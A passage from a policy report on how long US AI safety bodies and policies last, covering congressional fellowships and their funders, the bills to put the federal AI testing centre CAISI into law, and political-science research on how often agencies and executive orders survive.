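It also leaves open how much people in the safer job achieve. Fellows can have a lasting effect by helping to pass laws, which stay in force after the people who drafted them leave. TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits its fellows with helping to pass a 2021 ban on imports made with forced labour from Xinjiang, and with helping to organise a Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The hearing got a lot of attention but didn't lead to a law.

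Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. It would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on it. The Senate added the measure to its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final act, so it did not become law.

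### Do alumni networks outlast any one post?

Legislation takes longer than a fellowship, but a programme that keeps sending fellows can continue the work. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* gives an example from nuclear energy. A fellow who served in 2020 and a later one both worked on the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in June 2024. The first fellow's work would have mattered less if nobody with similar expertise had followed.

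Programmes can also spread by imitation. According to TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, modelled a fellowship for young scientists and engineers on TechCongress and wrote it into the 2020 defence authorisation. The Defense Department runs it jointly with Congress. Unlike TechCongress, the fellowship has a basis in law.

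The network around CSET shows how personal contacts help people move from one post to the next. Matheny left CSET for the White House, brought in Buchanan, and later headed the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. These organisations kept their staff and went on training people after the Biden administration ended.

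However, Matheny and Buchanan no longer had the authority they had held under Biden. An expert at a think tank can advise an official but cannot make the official's decisions. The network kept some access to government because it also included people Republicans would hire. Horizon runs its AI security workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, which probably helps.

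Alumni networks outlast single posts, but they preserve expertise and contacts better than they preserve any particular policy. Former fellows also disagree with one another. Some Horizon alumni have published essays against the view that AI could be catastrophic, and others have argued against heavy regulation, so not every alumnus is a lasting gain for AI safety.

### Do the funders gain influence?

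In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Horizon fellows were working for three senators who were leading the Senate's AI legislation, and for a fourth who had proposed licences for advanced AI. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives great weight to risks of human extinction.

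Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction risk would push aside problems AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies.

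Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue policy goals, does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, and does not send fellows to particular offices. He also argued that without in-house experts, government offices risk being overpowered by corporate lobbyists. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and denied that money motivated it. Several of the senators' offices answered that members make the decisions and that senior staff supervise the fellows.

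An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document complicates Horizon's reply. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also welcomed ideological diversity and said that candidates need not hold any particular view. By the time Bordelon wrote, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the sentence about shared interests.

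Donors can have influence without instructing fellows. By paying for specialists in AI and biosecurity, they decide which subjects get extra staff in Senate offices that cannot afford their own specialists. Even if fellows disagree about the answers, they can make those subjects harder to ignore. The claim that the arrangement serves Moskovitz's financial interests is weaker, because he promised in 2023 to give away any returns from Anthropic and in 2025 transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

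How far a programme depends on one donor also matters. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations, gave $11.8 million (39 per cent) of the $30.1 million in grants to Horizon that appear in tax filings for 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. TechCongress takes no corporate money and lets no single funder supply more than a fifth of its budget, so the same accusation is harder to sustain against it.

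Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the criticism in July 2024, when he wrote to four agencies, including the Commerce Department, to ask which staff they had borrowed under the 1970 act to carry out Biden's AI order. In September he sent similar questions to RAND, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* accused large technology companies of shaping policy from the inside. Much of his evidence concerned philanthropy by people who had made their money in technology, not companies paying their own employees to write rules.

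His complaint about secrecy was stronger. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, so nobody can say how many borrowed AI staff the government has or who pays them. Even the details of Buchanan's assignment became public only after a freedom of information request.

No rule change appears to have followed, even though Cruz became chairman of the committee in January 2025 and had more power to pursue the matter. The Washington Examiner's April 2026 article on Buchanan mentions the letters but no reform, and Horizon was recruiting for executive offices three months later. Buchanan pointed out that Trump had also used the 1970 act to hire AI experts, which gives this administration a reason not to change the act.

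The dispute still affects how secure these posts are. A fellow paid by a nonprofit costs the host little, so a budget cut is less likely to end the placement. But opponents can attack the fellow's funder, a risk civil servants don't face because the government pays them, and the host can avoid the argument by not renewing the placement.

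## Does a law protect an AI safety body?

If Congress wrote CAISI into law, no president or commerce secretary could close it without Congress. They could still leave it short of staff, without a director or with nothing important to do, and Congress could stop funding it. Each of these has happened to other federal bodies established by law. CAISI has no such law, although members of both parties have been trying to pass one since 2024.

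### What a statute changes

CAISI exists because one commerce secretary decided to create it in 2023 and another decided to keep it in 2025. If a law required the centre, a secretary who wanted to close it would first have to persuade Congress to repeal that law. A secretary also could not drop tasks that the law required, whereas Lutnick was able to drop the work on authenticating content.

How well such a duty protects an agency depends on its wording and on whether anyone can enforce it. The law that helped FEMA in court was unusual because it limited what the agency's parent department could do. Most laws that create an agency just name it, list its tasks and let the president's officials decide how many people will carry them out. If the officials choose too few, it can be hard to find anyone with the right to sue.

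### The bills to write CAISI into law

In 2024, committees in both houses approved bills to give the US AI Safety Institute, or a similar centre at NIST, a basis in law. Neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate before that Congress ended. In February 2026, senators reused the title of their 2024 bill for a new one, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

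In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* for public comment on 4 June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). An early part of the draft contained a section on CAISI and a three-year block, which Congress could renew, on state laws about how developers build AI models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a single bill that broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills.

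The part on CAISI became H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The bill does not block state laws, which probably made the vote easier.

The committee postponed the debate over the centre's funding. Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte said his own bill's figure was too low and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the figure to endanger the bill, according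 to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

By IFP's estimates, a minimal CAISI would cost more than $20 million, and $100 million would more than cover all its tasks. But Congress could pass H.R. 9363 and keep providing $10 million.

### Would H.R. 9363 have prevented the losses of 2026?

The bill would have helped most with the centre's exclusion from decisions. It would require the White House to include the centre's director whenever it brings agencies together on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Under the bill, Trump's aides could not lawfully have left the director out of the talks behind the June order on model testing, but they could still have heard the director's views and given the work to the NSA.

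It would have done less to protect publication. The director "may" publish an evaluation when he or she thinks it appropriate. This gives the choice to the director instead of the national cyber director, who reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. But a director whom the commerce secretary can dismiss would probably follow an instruction from the White House. The centre would also need a company's consent before publishing any information the company had provided. Reports on American models might therefore stay as rare as they are now, and the centre could cite the law as the reason.

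The bill would not have kept Collin Burns in his job. The secretary would have to appoint a qualified director within three months of enactment, but the director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The deadline covers only the first appointment, so it would not prevent a later vacancy like the one that followed Chris Fall's resignation.

Other clauses would make it harder to weaken the centre without anyone noticing. It would have to evaluate the most advanced American models as well as those of foreign adversaries, though it would still need the companies' voluntary cooperation. The secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps. The centre could also pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns, which would help it compete with AI companies. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap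 of 15, but withdrew that one too.

The bill's protection would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the protection would lapse in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money.

A determined committee chairman who could never get a permanent law repealed can sometimes let a temporary one lapse. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed during the autumn 2025 shutdown and again in early 2026, even though most members of both parties supported it. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants changes on free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A stopgap now keeps the law in force until 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's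 *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

### Where the bills stand in the lame-duck session

A lame-duck session is the period between an election and the start of the next Congress, when members who have lost or are retiring can still vote. This one ends on 3 January 2027.

| Measure | What it would do | Last formal step | Position in early December 2026 |
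|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Write CAISI into law and block some state AI laws for three years | Released for comment on 4 June | Never introduced as a single bill, though Obernolte has suggested recombining its parts |
| H.R. 9363 | Write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year | Science Committee approved it on 25 June | No reported vote of the full House |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Put safety duties on developers of the most advanced models | Introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July | Trahan is rewriting it and has not published the new text |

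The FRONTIER Act would mainly regulate companies. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, would have to report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary would need technical staff to make that judgement, so the act could give CAISI a lot of work. As of September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action after the July referral, and Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

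In September Obernolte said the separate bills could become one again in time for a December House vote. That month a bipartisan group of ten members, including him and Trahan, asked House leaders to speed up the AI bills that committees had already approved, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (roughly, "Republicans in the US try to lock in weak AI regulation") that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer legislation before the new Congress.

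Vedomosti reports that CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 under that legislation, which does not match H.R. 9363. Either the negotiators have adopted Obernolte's figure or the newspaper was describing the June draft. No combined text has been published, and $20 million is the only figure that a committee has approved.

Congress could also pass H.R. 9363 as part of the annual defence bill, which is how it passed the 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend. But the AI measures that members were trying to add in November concerned chip exports to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which does not mention CAISI among them. With a month left and no reported Senate agreement, H.R. 9363 is more likely to lapse than pass, despite its unanimous committee vote. In the meantime CAISI depends on the stopgap. Agencies funded this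 way generally keep spending at the previous year's rate, which for CAISI is $10 million a year.

### What the Democratic majorities want

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the result at 259 seats or more to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring.

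A Democratic Congress is likely to want stricter rules for AI developers, but it is less clear that it will choose CAISI to apply them. Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate intelligence committee, wants NIST to lead the testing and verification of models, which would suit CAISI well.

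Other Democrats would give the work to agencies other than CAISI. Josh Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced a bill on 10 November that would require developers to give the NSA access to their models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown of dangerous systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a federal agency to oversee it. If one of these plans became law, CAISI might gain a firm legal basis just as its most important work went to another agency.

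Trump can veto any of these bills. Democrats are 31 votes short of the two thirds they would need in the House to override him, and 11 short in the Senate. They are also four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most Senate bills, so even a bill Trump liked would need some Republican support.

From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas without the president's signature, and they could demand the instructions that reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing. The investigations they have promised so far focus on chip sales, surveillance, the White House's ties to industry and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The chairs will also write the next round of spending bills, where they could raise CAISI's budget without first passing an authorisation. For the next two years, these powers may help the centre more than a statute that Trump's officials would carry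 out.

### Three bodies that had a law

| Body and year of its law | Does it exist on paper? | Does it do its original work? | Does the work affect decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 2018 | Yes | Partly | Yes, though probably less than before |
| White House pandemic preparedness office, 2022 | Yes | Hardly any by mid-2025 | No sign of it by mid-2025 |
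| Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 | Yes | No, since 1995 | No, except through old reports |

In his first term, Trump signed the law that created CISA. He dismissed its first director, Chris Krebs, in November 2020, after Krebs vouched for the security of the election that Trump lost. Trump's second administration accused the agency of censorship and cut back its help to state election officials. House Democrats say that nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the workforce, have been "fired, sidelined, or pushed out", according to MeriTalk.

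The agency had also gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, on 9 November 2026 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). The law contributed to the vacancy because it requires the Senate to confirm the director. Senator Rick Scott of Florida reportedly blocked the previous nominee, Sean Plankey, after the Department of Homeland Security cancelled a Coast Guard contract with a shipyard in his state. H.R. 9363 would not require Senate approval for CAISI's director, so the secretary could appoint someone faster, but could also dismiss them just as quickly.

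CISA therefore partly failed the working test, because its law listed duties without saying how many people should perform them. It did better on influence, since Trump's June order made it one of the three agencies responsible for classified AI testing. The law was still worth having, as Rand Paul said in 2024 that he would like to eliminate the agency and has not been able to do so as a committee chairman. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA and protections for its staffing. If Congress adopts these protections, they could do more for the agency than the law that created it, though appropriators would have to renew them every year.

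The pandemic office fared worse. In 2018 Trump's first administration broke up the National Security Council's team on global health threats. After Covid-19, Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, partly to give that work a permanent home in the White House. Biden opened it in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general. After Trump returned, he gave responsibility for pandemics to Gerald Parker, an adviser at the National Security Council. By the time Parker resigned in July 2025, almost nobody worked at the office. It had failed both the working and the influence tests within six months of the transition, although Congress had not repealed any part of the law that created it.

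The office was easy to empty because its purpose was to advise the president, and a law cannot make a president take advice. This weakens the requirement in H.R. 9363 that the White House include CAISI's director in its discussions of AI, and is a reason for caution about moving CAISI's leaders into the White House. A testing centre at NIST can still be useful to companies, foreign partners and Congress if the president ignores it, but a White House office is of little use if he does.

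Congress both created and closed the Office of Technology Assessment. It set up the office in 1972 to give its members independent advice on technology, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In November 1994 Republicans won both houses for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut the cost of Congress. They stopped funding the office, which closed in September 1995. It had cost about $22 million a year, close to what H.R. 9363 would authorise for CAISI. Some Republicans also resented its criticism of Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans, but it would have been easy to cut anyway because it was small and had little support among voters.

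The 1972 law still stands, so Congress could revive the Office of Technology Assessment with an appropriation alone. House appropriators proposed $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final spending law left it out, and Congress has relied on the Government Accountability Office for some of the same work. The office has existed only in law for three decades. Of the three cases, it is the most relevant to a change in control of Congress. The majorities arriving in January 2027 are friendlier to AI safety than the one that arrived in 1995 was to technology assessment, but a later Congress could end CAISI's $10 million as the 1995 Congress ended the office's funding.

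### The price of a law

Supporters of CAISI may have to accept limits on state AI laws to get a statute. The June draft included a three-year block that would have displaced the safety laws for advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposed the block, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that three years is a very long time in AI.

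The industry argues that 50 sets of rules are costly, especially for small companies, and that states may define the same product differently. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said the aim was a harmonised national approach and that overriding states was not a goal in itself. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections.

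The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This would remove most of the bill's drawbacks for the states, but also much of the reason for the industry or the White House to support it. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

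Giving up state laws in exchange for H.R. 9363 alone would be bad for AI safety. State laws put binding duties on companies and don't depend on who is president, while the bill would secure a centre that can test only the models companies agree to submit. Giving them up for the FRONTIER Act is easier to defend because federal duties would replace the state ones, though Congress could later weaken a single federal law in one vote. H.R. 9363 passed its committee without any block on state laws, so its supporters don't need to offer one unless House leaders insist on a combined bill.

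A statute would also fix the centre's mandate at the time Congress wrote it. H.R. 9363 lists particular attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model or planting instructions in its input, and some of these may matter less in five years. The bill leaves some room for change by letting the director define which systems count as advanced and add other necessary work. In committee, members added the task of assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own, which Lutnick's 2025 mission did not mention. But the bill also denies the centre any regulatory power and forbids governments at every level from using what companies share with it to regulate them. Changing that rule would take another law, whereas without a statute a future commerce secretary could negotiate different terms with companies.

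A law also attracts political attention. As a $10 million item inside NIST, the centre has been cheap enough for most members of Congress to ignore, but at $100 million it would have to compete for funding with better-known programmes. Its supporters in Congress could cite its annual report as evidence, and its opponents could use the report each year to ask why it was testing American companies' models at all. CISA attracted hostility when its director contradicted the president about an election. A testing centre could provoke similar hostility if it found a dangerous flaw in a model that the White House wanted to promote.

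## How long do executive orders and government bodies usually last?

The bodies that lost their staff or funding despite being backed by a law, such as the pandemic office, do not show how often this happens. Political scientists have tried to measure it. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* found that presidents had revoked only about a quarter of the executive orders issued since 1937. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of 1997 (59 per cent, although Lewis gives 62).

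These averages are a poor guide to how long AI safety orders and bodies last, partly because they cover thousands of routine orders and partly because they count an order as surviving even if nobody follows it. An executive order looks safer than an agency on average, but Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day and kept the US AI Safety Institute.

### How researchers measure survival

Researchers can estimate how long agencies last using survival analysis, a method also used in medicine to study how long patients live. For each year, researchers take everything that existed at the start and calculate the share that ended during the year, called the hazard rate. This method includes agencies that are still open, whereas averaging only the lifetimes of closed agencies would give too low a figure.

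If a government opens 100 offices, then closes 10 in the first year and nine of the remaining 90 in the second, the hazard rate is 10 per cent in both years, even though the number of closures fell. At that rate, about 66 of the offices would still be open after four years and 35 after ten.

An office that is still open also provides evidence. CAISI opened in November 2023 and still existed in December 2026, so it would add about three years of survival and no closure to the data. Researchers call such cases "censored" because they know how long the office has lasted so far but not when it will close. In Lewis's data, 175 of the 426 agencies (41 per cent) were censored.

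Researchers can then compare hazard rates under different conditions, such as friendly and hostile presidents. Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates how much each condition multiplies the hazard rate without assuming how the rate changes as an agency ages. If a condition raises the hazard rate by 67 per cent, a 3 per cent chance of closure becomes about 5 per cent.

### Which executive orders do presidents revoke?

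In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) used survival analysis to study how long executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 lasted. She tested fixed features of each order, such as whether it concerned foreign policy, and political conditions that change over time. Orders were more likely to be revoked when the sitting president disagreed with the one who had signed them.

Executive orders lasted longer if the president signed them while in conflict with Congress. Thrower, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, attributes this to their better quality and the wider agreement behind them. If so, Biden's AI order should have been more likely to last, because Republicans controlled the House when he signed it.

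Presidents can amend or supersede an order as well as revoke it. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript, finds that presidents altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 through later orders. They revoked 31 per cent, amended 21 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, with some orders altered in more than one way. Presidents made fewer changes when they faced a hostile Congress or high public disapproval, and the effect was strongest for large changes. Fewer than 1 per cent of the amendments essentially rewrote an order.

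Lowande and Poznansky rechecked Thrower's data and extended them to 2021, counting about 1,600 revocations among roughly 6,500 orders. They also found errors, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. Correcting the errors left her main results broadly intact, but most of the estimated political effects could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on which other factors the model included. The most robust result was that disagreement between presidents makes revocation more likely.

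A single order also inflates the revocation totals. In 1986 Ronald Reagan used it to revoke more than 360 executive orders, about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House described them as "obsolete or inactive", and most had already served their purpose. Without Reagan's order, the share of orders that presidents revoked falls from about a quarter to under a fifth.

Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents had an average 11 per cent chance of revoking an order during the next presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signing president's party had also controlled Congress. So most orders survive a change of party, at least on paper.

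An order's practical effects can also make it harder to reverse. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of orders that moved, released or set aside government property or staff, compared with 30 per cent of other orders. In 2015, for example, Obama ordered local police to return tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the military had given them. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the military had already destroyed much of the equipment, and the number of weapons in circulation did not generally increase.

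Most AI safety instructions don't leave anything so hard to undo. A requirement that companies report to the government every quarter stops producing information when a president revokes it, but other people can keep using tests or a public database that an order paid for.

### Policies that change with every party

Some orders change each time the presidency changes party. Reagan introduced the "Mexico City policy", which denies US aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. Bill Clinton, Obama and Biden each revoked it, while George W. Bush and Trump restored it. Schedule F, a job category that weakens protection for career officials, has started to follow the same pattern.

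Foster (2025), in *Persistent unilateral action*, uses a mathematical model to explain why some orders escape this cycle. In the model, two rival interest groups spend money or effort to influence Congress and two successive presidents. If the first president signs an order that helps one group, that group gains resources and can put more pressure on the next president to leave the policy alone. The more a policy strengthens its supporters, the more likely it is to last. A group too weak to get a law passed can therefore still benefit from a sympathetic president's order.

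The federal approach to cannabis shows how a policy can outlast the document that created it. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to interfere with legal cannabis markets in the states. Trump's first attorney general, Jeff Sessions, withdrew that guidance, but no enforcement followed.

In the model, a successful policy strengthens its supporters, though it can also provoke its opponents. Requiring companies to report on their AI models gave the government information, but it did not obviously give any group money or members to defend the requirement, and the companies bore the cost. On this theory, the requirement would have been vulnerable even if agencies had finished the rule.

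### Are government agencies immortal?

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied 421 federal agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended. His work supported a common belief that government agencies almost never close. Lewis pointed out that the method favoured survivors because it missed agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the cabinet departments, which may last longer than independent ones.

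Lewis instead used the government's official manual, which lists abolished agencies. He followed each agency year by year from its creation, which produced about 6,500 observations. He counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count agencies that were only renamed or moved whole into a larger agency.

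Lewis's definition of termination affects the result. The US AI Safety Institute changed its name and some of its tasks but stayed inside NIST, so it would count as a survivor. The UK AI Security Institute changed its name and part of its remit in 2025, then moved to another department in 2026, so under a strict reading of Lewis's rule it could count as terminated, even though it kept most of its research. Kaufman's much lower death rate therefore comes partly from what he counted and partly from how he defined a death.

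Politics was one of the main causes of termination in Lewis's data. In the 1950s Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its functions to two other agencies. The bureau had angered members of Congress, partly by making unwelcome predictions of cotton prices. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. They also closed the National Biological Service, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey.

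The table shows Lewis's estimates of how different conditions affected the hazard rate, and whether each condition applied to the US AI institute in 2025.

| Condition | Effect on the yearly risk of termination | Did it apply to the institute in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| The president's party differs from that of the president at its creation | About 67 per cent higher | Yes |
| One party holds the presidency and Congress | About twice as high | Yes |
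| The House has changed party since its creation | Perhaps 30 per cent higher, but uncertain | No |
| Congress created the body by law | About half as high | No |
| The body was meant to be temporary | Between three and four times as high | No |
| The body has its own line in the budget | No clear effect | It had a sum within NIST's budget |

The change of president and the return of one-party control together would have made the institute's risk in 2025 more than three times what it was in 2024. Democrats will end one-party control when they take over Congress in January 2027, and the estimated risk will fall. But Lewis's method would also count the new Democratic House as unfriendly to the institute, because Republicans held the House when Biden's administration created it. The new House is likely to want more AI safety work than the old one, so party labels are only a rough guide to what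 politicians think of a particular body.

### Age, money and design

Scholars disagreed about whether agencies become less likely to be abolished as they age. Some thought a new agency is most vulnerable at the start, before it has built support among the people it serves. Others thought it is safest then, while the politicians who created it still hold power.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used Lewis's data and found that an agency's risk of termination rises and then falls with age. Over its first 50 years, the risk is highest about five years after the agency begins work. They suggest that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is loyal and competent, and learn this mostly from rare failures. CAISI and its British counterpart will both turn five in November 2028, the month of the next US presidential election.

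Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies are less likely to be terminated when the federal deficit is high, although politicians usually defend closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay departing staff and often move the work elsewhere. In 1996 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that abolishing her department would save little, because most of its programmes would have to continue under another agency.

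Carpenter and Lewis also report that, apart from the effect of a statute, Lewis's earlier work found that some agencies with more insulation from political control lasted longer. This insulation can include rules that stop the president from dismissing an agency's leaders at will. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter, Congress can no longer give that protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, so the older results may overstate how much insulation would help a new agency last.

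Congress can end a federal programme but keep the agency that runs it, or the reverse. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that Congress regularly cut or ended domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003, and was more likely to do so when its partisan make-up had changed since the programme began. This is a reason to watch congressional elections as well as presidential ones for a body like CAISI, which depends on yearly funding from Congress.

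### What are the odds for a two-year-old unit?

Lewis's totals of 251 terminations in about 6,500 agency-years give a rough average risk of just under 4 per cent a year. Adjusting this average for the effect of an unfriendly president gives a risk of about 3 per cent a year under a president of the founding party and 5 per cent under one from the other party.

A two-year-old unit without a statute, facing a hostile president whose party also controls Congress, would be in more danger than the average agency. Its annual risk is plausibly near 10 per cent. Doubling the 5 per cent average for each of these disadvantages would overstate the risk, because the average already includes many agencies that had them. At 10 per cent a year, the unit would have about a two-in-three chance of surviving a four-year term, compared with about four in five at 5 per cent.

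These odds are better than many people expected for the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025, but they are quite uncertain. Lewis left out offices too small to appear in the government's manual, and a small centre within a larger agency may be easier to close than the bodies he studied. The estimate also assumes that the current administration treats agencies as past ones did.

The more serious problem for planning is that the estimate measures only whether the unit exists. In 2026, CAISI continued to exist legally but lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. These losses would not count as a termination, so a unit with a two-in-three chance of surviving could have a much lower chance of still doing useful work.

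An executive order can stay in force for decades without having much effect, because agencies don't always comply with it. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, a study of 103 orders from 1988 to 2004, found that agencies were more likely to do so when the order was specific and they had the capacity to carry it out. Agencies with more protection from presidential control were less responsive to orders that the White House had drafted without them.

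### Are AI orders typical?

Most of the 6,500 orders in these studies had little in common with Biden's AI order. Some set aside public land, exempted individual officials from compulsory retirement or closed government offices for holidays. Lowande and Poznansky left ceremonial orders out of their main analysis, but many routine ones remained. A new president has much more reason to revoke a well-known order that he criticised during his campaign than an old decision about a bird refuge. The average chance of revocation therefore probably understates the chance for a prominent AI order.

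The thousands of orders also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent tests. The presidency changed party only eight times between 1937 and 2013, presidents often revoke several orders together, and one revocation can require others. Lowande and Poznansky name this as one likely reason the statistical results are so fragile.

Thrower notes that presidents revoke orders especially in their first year, but the number has varied between recent transitions. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. In 2025, Trump rescinded 78 Biden orders and memoranda on his first day. *Swept Away* (Rudalevige 2026) reports that he soon went on to rescind more than 100 directives issued by several presidents over six decades.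 The 78 include memoranda, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is still large.

Trump also issued 217 executive orders in the first ten months of his second term, compared with an average of 46 a year over the previous five decades. He signed them while his party controlled both houses of Congress. Thrower found that orders signed in conflict with Congress last longer. Many of Trump's orders could therefore be short-lived under a president of the other party.

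Laws and budgets may be less dependable than the older studies imply, because an administration can leave them in place without carrying them out. Congress passed the TikTok ban by wide margins, but Trump repeatedly told the attorney general not to enforce it. By June 2025, the Government Accountability Office had almost 40 open investigations into whether the administration had illegally withheld money that Congress had approved. The office made eight decisions on such cases in Trump's first term and two under Biden.

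A future president could reverse many of Trump's orders in a day, but Rudalevige argues that this alone would not restore the institutions and expertise the government has lost. He also thinks later presidents may want to keep some of the changes to the civil service.

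## Do political ties and the word "security" change how long a position lasts?

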